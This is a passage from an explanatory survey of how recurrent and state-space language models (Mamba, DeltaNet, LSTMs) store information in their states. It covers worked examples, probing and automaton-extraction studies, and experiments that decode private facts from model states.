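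Their explanation is that each layer computes its gates from its representation of the current token. In the unmarked version, this representation doesn't clearly show that the entry matches the name until nearly ten layers in, and the gates don't reflect the match until several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number have already processed it with unsuitable gates, even though the state had enough room for it.

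### Rebuilding a signal from coefficients

For some states, a formula can approximately recover the past input. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) treats the input as a signal, meaning a number that varies over time. The state stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the whole signal so far.

Suppose the signal so far is the curve x², with time rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On this interval, the first three Legendre polynomials, a standard set of building blocks, are P₀ = 1, P₁ = x and P₂ = (3x² − 1)/2. The curve is a sum of these:

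x² = 1/3 P₀ + 0 P₁ + 2/3 P₂

A state with two coefficients holds 1/3 and 0, which reconstructs a flat line at 1/3, the average of the signal. With the third coefficient, 2/3, the formula reconstructs the curve exactly. This requires no trained decoder because the polynomials are known in advance.

As new input arrives, the same interval has to cover a longer history, so all the coefficients change. For a version that gives every part of the past equal weight, Gu and colleagues derive the update

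c_{k+1} = (1 − A/k) c_k + (1/k) B f_k

where c is the vector of coefficients, f_k is the input at step k, and A and B are a fixed matrix and a fixed vector that follow from the choice of polynomials. The first entries of A and B are both 1, so the first coefficient is simply the running average of the input. The others record progressively finer detail.

The accuracy of this approximation depends on how smooth the signal is. If the signal's slope never exceeds L, the error is at most proportional to tL/√N, where t is the length of the history and N the number of coefficients. Doubling the length of the history therefore requires four times as many coefficients to keep the same bound. For smoother signals, the error falls faster as N grows. In one test, Gu and colleagues accurately reconstructed a million steps of smoothly varying random noise from 256 numbers. An LSTM failed at the same task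 with only 1,000 steps.

Storing a million steps of a smooth signal in 256 numbers does not violate the counting bound, because neighbouring values largely determine one another. Text is not smooth in this way, because the next token can be almost anything and its index in the vocabulary has no useful relation to the previous token's index.

Mamba descends from this work, but its states no longer have a ready-made decoder. In HiPPO, each number in the state is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights are the same for every signal. Gu and Dao took only Mamba's initial decay rates from HiPPO theory. Training can change them, and the step size and the vector B depend on the current input. In the simplest case, with one number per channel, they show that the update becomes

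hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ

where the layer computes the gate gₜ from its input. If the state starts at 0 and is now 2, the input may have been 2 with a gate of 1, or 4 with a gate of 0.5. Only the gate can settle which, and the snapshot does not include it. In a long text, the weight on each input depends on the gates at all later tokens. As *TIDES* (2026) points out, the step size is now a learned gate and no longer measures the time between samples, so the state has no fixed time axis along which to draw a curve.

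Even a perfect reconstruction would yield only a layer's inputs, which are learned features rather than words. Researchers therefore have to train a decoder on examples to recover text from a Mamba state. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) does this to measure what real models forget, and a later section covers the results.

### When keys overlap

Linear attention and its successors store values under keys, and a small example shows what happens when keys overlap. Let the keys have two entries each and the values be single numbers, so that the state is a pair of numbers. The first token writes the value 5 under the key (1, 0), and the second writes 2 under (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Plain addition gives

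S = 5 · (1, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6)

A query equal to the first key returns 6.2 instead of 5, and one equal to the second returns 5.0 instead of 2. The values interfere because the read equation of linear attention adds 0.6 times the other value to each answer.

Someone who knows the keys can still recover both original values, a and b, by solving a + 0.6b = 6.2 and 0.8b = 1.6, which give a = 5 and b = 2. The model could also get the first value if it produced the query (1, −0.75). This query is at right angles to the second key, so the second value contributes nothing and the read returns exactly 5. This example doesn't show whether a trained model produces such queries.

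The delta rule does better on the most recent write. After the first token, the state is (5, 0), and reading it with the second key returns 3. The layer wants 2, so with a write strength of 1 it adds a correction of −1 under that key:

S = (5, 0) − 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, −0.8)

The second key now returns exactly 2.0, but the first returns 4.4, because the correction also changed the state in the first key's direction. An outsider can still recover the original values. Nazari and Rusch (2026) point out in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that the delta rule is equivalent to plain addition of corrected values, here 5 and −1. An outsider who has the keys can solve for these two numbers. One who also knows the order and strength of the writes can work out that the second value was −1 + 3 = 2.

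A third write makes this impossible in two dimensions. Suppose the model uses plain addition and also writes 1 under the key (0, 1). The state becomes (6.2, 2.6), but the values 2, 7 and −3 under the same three keys give the same state. With three unknowns and two equations, infinitely many combinations fit, even when the keys are known perfectly. Knowing something about the values can help. If all three are digits from 0 to 9, then 5, 2 and 1 is the only solution. Overlap therefore prevents a linear read from separating the values, but a decoder with enough prior information about them may still separate them if the stored numbers are precise enough.

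A head in Qwen3.5-2B has 128 key dimensions, so linear reads can keep at most 128 values apart. The head processes one key and one value per token, so by the 129th token at the latest, its keys can no longer all be linearly independent. This limit of 128 is far below 4.2 million, which is one reason interference matters long before the state runs out of bits. Gates soften the limit by letting a head write some tokens weakly and fade others, but what fades is also lost to later queries.

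*Integral DeltaNet* (Oh, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that no choice of gates can always avoid this trade-off. Its example stores "no" under one key and "yes" under two others that add up to the first. Any linear read of the first key is then the sum of the reads of the other two, so if both of those return "yes", the first does too. With queries spread evenly over the three keys, plain linear attention is wrong two times out of three, and Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet are wrong at least one time out of three, even with the best possible gates. The paper's design adds a second state that keeps a weighted average of earlier versions of the first state. It can answer all three queries correctly because the average still contains the "no" from before the later writes weakened it.

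Trained models do not use all the dimensions of their states. Nazari and Rusch measure this with the effective rank of a state, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it responds in different directions. A matrix that responds equally in 128 directions has an effective rank of 128, and one with a single dominant direction has an effective rank close to 1. The states of trained linear attention models tend to have low effective ranks, and Nazari and Rusch could often remove about half of the key dimensions from pretrained models with only a modest loss in prediction quality. This is consistent with the counting argument, since the bits are available but the models store their content in few directions.

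A low effective rank also makes reads more sensitive to errors in the query. If the effective rank is one sixteenth of the maximum, then in the worst case the relative error in the output is at least four times the relative error in the query. This happens when the correct query points in a weak direction of the state and the error points in a strong one.

### What a predictor can discard

A model can predict what comes next without being able to reconstruct everything that came before. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that in control theory, a state is a summary of the history that is sufficient to predict the future. If two histories give the same probabilities for every possible future, a model can merge them into one state without making worse predictions. In 1989, the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the term "causal state" for such a group of histories.

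Suppose a machine has two coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The machine picks one at random and keeps tossing it, and an observer sees only the results. Each head multiplies the odds that it is the first coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The probability that it is the first coin is therefore 80% after one head, and also 80% after two heads and a tail in any order. Only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters for prediction. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 ways, but there are only 21 possible differences. A predictor that keeps only the difference needs 4.4 bits instead of 20 and predicts just as well, but its state doesn't preserve the order of the tosses.

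Now let the machine switch coins with a probability of 10% after each toss. The coin in use has become a hidden state that changes over time, which makes the machine a hidden Markov model. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. Here a single number b is enough, the probability that the next toss uses the first coin. When the observer sees a head, b changes in two steps:

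b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

b_new = 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′)

The first line updates b for the head, and the second for the possible switch. If b starts at 0.5, the head raises it to 0.8 and the possible switch lowers it to 0.74. A head followed by a tail leaves b at 0.43, while a tail followed by a head leaves it at 0.57. The order now matters because the machine may have switched since the earlier toss. Different sequences lead to exactly the same b less often than before, but this one number still contains everything useful for prediction, however long the sequence. Early tosses affect b less and less as more tosses follow.

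*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found belief states in small transformers trained to predict the output of hidden Markov models. For a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur form a fractal. A linear map from the residual stream reproduced this fractal, although the network had never received the hidden states or the beliefs. For another process, the researchers had to combine activations from several layers. Some beliefs in that process give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the distant future, and the last layer needs only the information that predicts the next token.

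*Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) reports a similar study that included recurrent networks, which matters here because a transformer's residual stream is not a recurrent state. The study used processes that no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate, but that the mathematics of quantum theory, or a generalisation of it, can describe compactly. In both kinds of network, the activations were arranged according to beliefs about the process's state, as defined in that compact description. The arrangement was largely the same across architectures.

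These were small networks and artificial processes whose correct beliefs the researchers could calculate, whereas nobody can list the hidden states of English. A linear map also shows only that the beliefs can be decoded. The networks may keep other information, since ordinary training does not require them to merge all histories that lead to the same predictions. The theory describes the least that a perfect predictor has to keep, not how much a real state contains.

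A small state can suffice for a very long input if the task requires remembering little. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and it remained perfect on sequences of more than a million tokens. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, so remembering what followed each of them takes at most 64 bits. A language model has a harder task, because a name from the first page may come up again on the tenth, and few texts lead to exactly the same predictions about what comes next. But training rewards the model for keeping a detail only as often as the detail improves a prediction, so details that later text rarely refers to are the natural ones to drop.

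### Tracking a situation that changes

Five balls in a row can be arranged in 120 different orders, so recording the current order takes only 7 bits. Some recurrent layers have plenty of room to store those bits but still cannot compute the correct order as they read a long list of swaps.

In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4, which has constant dynamics, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ when they have a fixed number of layers. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Transformers have the same limitation when they answer without writing out intermediate steps. Combining a long series of permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as most computer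 scientists believe but nobody has proved, then no model with this limitation can combine arbitrarily long series of these permutations.

The proof uses the fact that the state is a sum of the writes from past tokens, each multiplied by the decay factors that come after it. In Mamba, every entry of the state has its own decay factor, so computing the state only requires multiplying and adding ordinary numbers, which shallow circuits can do in parallel. A classic recurrent network applies a nonlinear function at every step, which prevents this shortcut, and a single layer can track the balls over any number of swaps.

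Merrill and colleagues assume that the precision of the numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision and to states that grow in proportion to the text, so more memory alone does not remove the limit. The theorem applies when the input grows but the number of layers stays fixed. Adding layers helps with longer inputs, and a deep model can track quite a few swaps before it fails.

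Experiments agree with the theory. Merrill and colleagues trained models on three tasks that each had 60 possible situations but followed different rules, and looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. A classic recurrent network needed only one layer at every sequence length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in both tasks where the order of the steps matters. The theorem does not predict this for one of those two tasks, which lies within TC⁰. The models may be unable to express a solution with a fixed number of layers, or training may fail to find one. S4 and Mamba did at least as well as transformers of the same depth.

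The same difficulty arises in tracking a chess game from a list of start and end squares, or tracking the values of variables in a program. If a probe fails to find the current chess position in a snapshot, the state may still contain all the moves. A more powerful decoder could then work out the position from them, even though the model never did.

Some later designs escape the limit by putting the nonlinear function back into the recurrence, as *M²RNN* (2026) does for a network with a matrix-valued state, but this makes parallel training harder. Others let each token multiply the state by a full matrix, which mixes the state's entries. Merrill and colleagues proved that one layer of this kind is enough to track the balls, and their trained version learned to do it.

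The delta rule also mixes entries, because it multiplies the old state by I − βkkᵀ. In its standard form, β is at most 1, so this factor can only shrink the state along the key. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, let β go up to 2, where the factor turns into a reflection. For the key (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the factor is the matrix

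[0 1; 1 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. It swaps two entries of the state exactly, as a swap of two balls requires.

At each token, Mamba-3 rotates pairs of state entries by an angle that depends on the input. For example, the layer can track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is even or odd by making a half turn at each 1. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, report a scaled accuracy of 100% on this task, compared with 3.9% for Mamba-2 and 4.1% for a version whose rotations do not depend on the input. On counting modulo 3, Mamba-3 scored 95.3% and Mamba-2 scored close to zero. Both tasks are within TC⁰, and Liang and Song did not test permutations of five objects. The order of rotations in the same plane does not affect the result, but the order of ball swaps does, so Mamba-3's rotations alone probably do not remove the limit that Merrill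 and colleagues proved.

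## What did researchers find inside earlier recurrent networks?

The recurrent networks that researchers studied in the 2010s had states of at most a few thousand numbers, so one person could inspect each number. A few had a clear meaning, but many others made sense only in combination, so researchers also trained classifiers on the state and studied how the whole state changes over time. Some of these methods depend on features that today's matrix-valued states lack.

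### Single units

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time, on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured each character by the value of one unit, meaning one entry of the vector c. One unit's value started high on every line and fell slowly until the line break. Other units turned on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation unit worked over a stretch of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back over only 100. The researchers suspect that such units first develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones.

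Most units had no such interpretation. An informal estimate from the same year was that about 5% did. Coloured text is also weak evidence, because researchers pick the units that look meaningful, and the colours don't show whether the network uses those units. Karpathy and colleagues did show that their LSTM predicted closing braces better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters. Its state must therefore have carried something useful from further back, but the result doesn't show which units carried it.

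The same networks made little use of some things they had just read. An LSTM that failed to predict the letters of "Mary" the first time the name appeared almost always failed in nearly the same way the second time.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a larger network, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, on 82 million Amazon reviews, again only to predict the next character (strictly, the next byte). When they fitted a classifier to its final states to separate positive from negative reviews, they noticed a single unit that tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on this unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

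Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, to test whether it also affected the output. The text read like praise at 1 and complaints at −1, as intended. They published samples but no score, so the size of the effect is unknown. The negative samples sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

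They suggest that sentiment may have ended up in one unit because of the LSTM's gates. The gates multiply the state entry by entry, which favors keeping a feature in a single entry. In a Gated DeltaNet head, no single entry has a special role, because applying the same rotation to all the keys and queries changes the numbers in the state but not the outputs. (Kimi Delta Attention does distinguish the rows, because it gates them separately.) This is one reason researchers now look for meaningful combinations of numbers in matrix states, for example with the sparse autoencoders described in a later section.

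### Removing units one at a time

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, made the search for single units systematic. They studied grammatical agreement, as in "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb has to agree with "boys" although "car" is closer. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained on Wikipedia. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

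Two units stood out, numbers 776 and 988. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "The boys near the cars" | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| "The boy near the cars" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| "The boy near the car" | 99.2% | – | – |

Unit 776 matters when the subject is plural and unit 988 when it is singular. No other unit consistently brought accuracy down to chance (50%) in the sentences with a misleading noun.

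In both number units, the input gate opens at the subject, so the unit stores the subject's number. The gate then mostly closes, so later nouns cannot overwrite it, and the forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb. A third unit, number 1150, is active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong connections to these gates, 7 to 16 standard deviations from the average. Its connections to the forget gates are positive and those to the input gates are negative. The three units therefore form a small circuit in which unit 1150, while active, makes the two number units keep what they have stored.

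When the verb came right after the subject, removing any single unit made little difference. Many other units, the short-range ones, encoded the grammatical number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the two long-range units almost always encoded the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb form. They suggest that the short-range units may interfere when this happens. If so, the state contained the correct number, and a decoder could have read it from a single unit, but the network's output didn't follow it.

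### Classifiers that test a hypothesis

Even a state with 15 numbers can be too complicated to understand by looking at it. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained small networks to solve arithmetic problems with nested brackets. Their best recurrent network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with only one state vector. Several of its 15 units seemed to respond to minus signs, but some also responded to other things.

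They therefore started from a hypothesis. For example, the network reads the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. One strategy solves the innermost brackets first, so after reading the 3 it holds −1 and has stored the 5 for later. Another keeps a running result for the whole expression, which at this point is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. For each strategy, one can work out the number it would hold after every symbol and train a linear model to predict that number from the state. Hupkes and colleagues called this a diagnostic classifier, an early form of what researchers now call a probe.

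On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running result and 0.52 with the values of the other strategy. The match was much worse for expressions whose brackets are nested on the right, and the decoded values changed gradually where a real running result would jump. The network apparently does something close to keeping a running result, but a correlation can't show that it uses the decoded value to reach its answer.

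In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) added that test for agreement, using the same kind of Wikipedia LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later examined. They trained classifiers to predict from each part of the network whether the verb should be singular or plural. The classifier trained on the second layer's memory vector c was the most accurate. Its accuracy, averaged over the words of a sentence, was 91% when the LSTM went on to choose the correct verb form and 65% when the LSTM chose the wrong one.

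They also trained a separate classifier for each position between subject and verb and tested each at all the others. The classifier trained at the subject did poorly at later positions, but those trained on the words in between worked at one another's positions. The LSTM evidently stores the subject's number in one form at the subject and in another soon afterwards. A probe trained on snapshots from one kind of position may therefore miss information that is present at another.

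In sentences the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore tried to repair the state right after the subject. The method uses the gradient of the classifier's error, the direction in which a small change to the state raises the error fastest. Moving the state the opposite way makes the classifier's prediction more correct. For a linear classifier with weights w, this amounts to

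h_new = h + η (y − p) w

where p is the probability the classifier gives to "plural", y is 1 if the subject really is plural and 0 if not, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the subject is plural but the classifier's score for "plural" is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27%. If w has length 2 and η is 0.5, the correction raises the score to 0.46 and the probability to 61%. The LSTM then reads the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

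Without corrections, the LSTM chose the right verb form in 78.1% of natural sentences and 70.7% of grammatical nonsense sentences. Giulianelli and colleagues report that the corrections greatly increased its accuracy. This shows that the later computation responds to the direction the classifier found. The corrections aren't a practical way to improve a model, because the experimenter has to know the right answer to make them.

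*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) studied a network that had to restore missing word endings in Basque. Even when the network predicted the wrong ending, classifiers could recover much of the grammatical information from its state. The classifiers had two hidden layers, though, so they may have inferred some of the answers rather than read them from the state.

### The state as a finite automaton

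Another approach is to replace the whole network with something a person can check. In the 1990s, C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others extracted finite automata from networks trained to accept or reject strings. A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them at each symbol.

They divided each unit's range into a few equal intervals, which split the space of possible states into boxes. Starting from the initial state, they fed in each possible symbol, noted which box the network landed in, and repeated this from every new box until no more appeared. Each box became a state of the automaton, and a standard procedure then merged states wherever this didn't change the result.

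A network that accepts strings with an even number of 1s might have a single unit, whose value is near 0.1 after an even number of 1s and near 0.9 after an odd number. Splitting the range at 0.5 gives an automaton with two states, in which a 1 always switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. This automaton explains the network completely. Extracted automata could even classify long strings better than the networks they came from, because small errors add up in a network's real-valued state but not in an automaton.

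The number of boxes doubles with every added unit, even with only two intervals each. Ten units give 1,024 boxes and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided most of this growth. They used L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton by asking questions about individual strings. In outline, their method works as follows:

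1. L* asks the network to classify selected strings and builds an automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method also divides the network's state space into a few large regions, which define a second automaton.
3. It compares the two automata on longer and longer strings. When they disagree about a string, it runs the network on that string.
4. If the network disagrees with the automaton from L*, L* uses the string to correct it. If the network agrees with it, the regions were too coarse, and the method splits one of them.
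5. It repeats this until the automata agree or time runs out.

One of their LSTMs had learned to recognise simple e-mail addresses and made no errors on its training or test data. Extraction soon showed that the network accepted "25.net", which isn't an e-mail address. Such counterexamples are useful even when the final automaton is incomplete.

The method suits tasks with a small number of distinct situations, but ordinary text has too many. Even if researchers recorded only whether each number is positive, a state like that of Qwen3.5-2B would have 2 to the power of 4.7 million boxes. Automata remain useful for artificial tasks such as tracking swapped balls, where researchers know the correct automaton in advance and can compare the network with it.

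### Fixed points and lines

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, treated a trained network as a physical system and looked for places where it comes to rest. They held the input x constant and searched for states h that make

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

as small as possible. F is the network's update rule, and the search changes h while the weights stay the same. Where q is zero, the update leaves the state unchanged, so this is a fixed point. Where q is merely small, the state moves slowly. Close to a fixed point h*, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one:

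hₜ₊₁ − h* ≈ J (hₜ − h*)

J is the matrix of derivatives of F at h*. Its eigenvalues determine how a small deviation from h* changes at each step. A deviation in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every step. It fades slowly if the eigenvalue is just below 1 and grows if the eigenvalue is above 1.

In one test, a network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to report the sign of the last pulse on each. Sussillo and Barak found eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of signs. They also found saddle points between these, which attract the network's state in most directions and repel it in a few. When a new pulse arrived, the state passed near a saddle point on its way to the next stable fixed point.

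Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the same analysis to language in *Reverse Engineering Recurrent Networks for Sentiment Classification Reveals Line Attractor Dynamics*. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and other recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. The fixed points lay roughly along a line. Deviations from the line died out quickly, while movement along it persisted because the eigenvalue in that direction was close to 1. This structure is called a line attractor. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words the other, so its final position reflected the total sentiment of the review.

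Radford and colleagues had also found sentiment in a single dimension, but that dimension was one unit, whereas a line attractor can involve many. The networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues were also trained on sentiment alone, so keeping other information would have helped them little. A running total alone cannot handle "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo later found that words such as "not" briefly move the state to a region where the next words have a different effect.

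Part of this analysis is simple algebra in today's linear recurrent layers. If a Mamba-2 head received the same key, value and decay α at every step, its state would approach one write divided by 1 − α, which is 100 times a single write at a decay of 0.99. A DeltaNet head without decay has infinitely many fixed points, because any state that already returns the right value for the current key stays unchanged. Anything the head has stored in directions orthogonal to that key also stays unchanged, much like a position along a line attractor. But in real text the keys, values and gates change with every token and depend on the layers below, so analysing one layer with a constant input leaves out most of what a language model does.

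### A code in layers

Most of these methods look for a direction in the state that represents a particular property. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that store a sequence differently. They trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as its next input.

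An example with only two symbols, + and −, shows the idea. The state is one number. The first symbol adds or subtracts 1, the second 0.4 and the third 0.16. The sequence + − + gives

1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76

The symbols can be read back one at a time from the number's sign. The number is positive, so the first symbol is +. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.24, so the second symbol is −. Adding 0.4 leaves 0.16, so the third is +. This works because each contribution is larger than all the later ones combined. A contribution's magnitude shows its position in the sequence, and anyone decoding the number must remove the larger contributions to see the smaller ones. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

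A linear probe on this state can only choose a cut-off and assign one symbol to each side. The eight possible sequences, in order of their state, are:

| State | −1.56 | −1.24 | −0.76 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol | − | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| Second symbol | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| Third symbol | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | + |

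A cut-off at zero identifies the first symbol correctly every time. The best cut-off for the second symbol is correct in six of eight cases, and the best for the third in five of eight, even though the state contains all three symbols exactly.

In the trained GRUs, each symbol has its own direction in the state, the same at every position in the sequence. The gates of the small networks close gradually as the sequence goes on, so the networks write each symbol more weakly than the one before. This layered code needs only 30 directions for 30 symbols in nine positions, whereas a separate direction for each combination would require 270, far more than the 64 dimensions of one of these networks.

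Csordás and colleagues tested the idea by editing the state. To replace one symbol, they subtracted its learned direction and added that of the new symbol, both scaled for the position. In the example above, changing the second symbol from − to + means adding 0.8, which gives 1.56, the state for + + +. They compared this with two edits that assume a separate set of dimensions, either for each position or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence:

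| Units in the GRU | Dimensions for each position | Dimensions for each pair | Layered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks have separate dimensions for each position. The scaled edit works on them too, probably because their gates also close one after another. Its success therefore does not mean that they rely on the layered code. Only the layered edit works in the 64-unit networks.

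Results from probes were consistent with this. On the 64-unit networks, a linear probe reached 1% accuracy, a small nonlinear probe 4%, and a probe that removes one symbol at a time 97%. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own output during the repetition, and so could not remove symbols in this way. On those, the linear probe reached 89%. How a network stores information can therefore depend on how it will later read it.

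Numerical precision limits such a code. In a toy version by Csordás and colleagues, each symbol had 0.4 times the weight of the one before, so the ninth had about 0.07% of the weight of the first. Rounding a snapshot coarsely would remove the last symbols first. The trained GRUs worked with 16-bit numbers, perhaps because many units store the same code.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs, and possibly state space models, can develop the same kind of code, but they tested only GRUs. The code also gives access to only one symbol at a time, in a fixed order. That is enough to repeat a list, but a language model often needs a particular detail from the middle of a text.

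## What can a trained decoder recover from a state, and what is lost?

Decoders trained on the states of Mamba and hybrid models have recovered private facts, standing instructions, an author's approximate age and, for short passages, nearly the whole text. But a decoder may fill gaps in the state with guesses based on its training examples or on the list of answers it can choose from. It can also miss information that is in the state if it is too simple or was trained on the wrong kind of snapshot.

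### Facts from a small part of a state

Fu and colleagues tested how much private information someone could infer from a small sample of a state. They wrote histories of invented people and gave them to Granite-4.0-H-350M, a small hybrid model with Mamba-2 layers. Each history included a private fact, called the condition, with four possible values, and one of four rules for how the model should respond to the command PING. They trained linear classifiers on the states for 96 people and tested them on the states for 32 others, whose histories were also worded differently.

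The classifiers received crude versions of 8,192 numbers from random places in the state, or 0.149% of it. Fu and colleagues rounded each number to eight bits and kept only the count of bits equal to 1. In their format, 1.0 is 00111000, which has a count of 3. Both 1.5 and −1.0 have a count of 4, so the classifiers can't tell those two apart. The classifiers still identified the condition in 68.8% of cases in one run and 82.8% in another, which used new histories and a new sample of numbers. They identified the rule every time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for both. Each run had only 64 test cases, so the gap of 14 percentage points between runs is a difference of nine cases.

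Fu and colleagues also used the training data to pick the most informative numbers. Just 32 of them were enough to identify the condition in 75.0% of cases in both runs. In the first run, these 32 came from 14 layers. The most informative numbers for the rule were mostly in the last two recurrent layers.

The classifier's perfect score for the rule may reflect the answer the model was about to give rather than a stored instruction. On Granite, the snapshot came after the PING command and just before the model's response, and the model followed its rule in at least 252 of 256 cases.

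The tests on Qwen3.5-2B avoid this problem because the snapshot came before any question or command that concerned the private content. Each history had a condition, a secret word and separate rules for three commands. The classifiers for all of these received the same 8,192 numbers, 0.174% of the state, and Fu and colleagues tested them on 128 new people in each run:

| Item to predict | First run | Second run | Guessing |
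|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Secret word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Rule for PING | 50.0% | 47.7% | 25% |
| Rule for STATUS | 43.0% | 43.8% | 25% |
| Rule for VERIFY | 35.2% | 40.6% | 25% |
| Condition and secret word | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |
| All three rules | 7.8% | 10.2% | 1.6% |

The classifier only has to choose among four known answers, which is much easier than finding an unknown fact. Identifying one of four equally likely answers with certainty takes 2 bits of information. A classifier needs at least about 1.1 bits from the state to be right 83.6% of the time, and at least about 0.04 bits to be right 35.2% of the time.

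The classifiers probably relied on traces of the items themselves rather than inferring the answers from other parts of the histories. Fu and colleagues assigned the rules independently, balanced the combinations of condition and secret word, and used new people and new wording for the tests.

In a further experiment, they chose the number of coordinates using only the condition, the secret word and the PING rule, then trained classifiers for the other two rules. The classifiers were right for 47 and 45 of 128 people, compared with 32 expected from guessing. Both results are statistically significant but weak. The model followed the same two rules for 123 and 124 people, so it clearly had access to information that the classifiers missed, either in the other 99.8% of the state, in the detail lost to rounding, or in the KV cache.

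Age is a different kind of target. Fu and colleagues gave Qwen the comments of 300 fictional authors from a published dataset and trained a model to estimate each author's age from 8,192 unrounded numbers in the state. The estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always answering with the median age. The comments need not mention an age, so the decoder may infer it from topics and vocabulary, much as a human reader could. This is a real privacy risk, but it doesn't show that the model had worked out the author's age. (The study also found that the power consumption of the hardware can reveal some private information from the state.)

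Each of these classifiers answers one question and needs labelled examples for it. Other readouts need no labels, such as the one in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which the next section covers.

### Persistence and use

To see how long the information lasts, Fu and colleagues continued the Qwen conversations with up to 24 exchanges that contained nothing private. They applied the original classifiers to the later states without retraining. As a control, they ran the same conversations with the condition replaced and the rules removed, keeping the number of tokens the same.

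After 24 exchanges (histories of about 950 tokens), the classifier for the condition was right in 42.2% of cases, compared with 21.1% in the control. For the response rule, the figures were 45.3% and 25.8%. The public part of the conversation is the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference.

These figures probably underestimate what the later states contain. As in the LSTMs of Giulianelli and colleagues, the model may store the same information differently at later positions. Measuring how much of the drop in accuracy comes from forgetting would require training new classifiers on the later snapshots.

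Fu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the recurrent state when it applies a rule. They took pairs of histories with the same public content but different rules for VERIFY. Before giving the command, they replaced all the recurrent matrices of one history with those of the other and left the KV cache in place. They then compared the logits of the two answers that the rules required.

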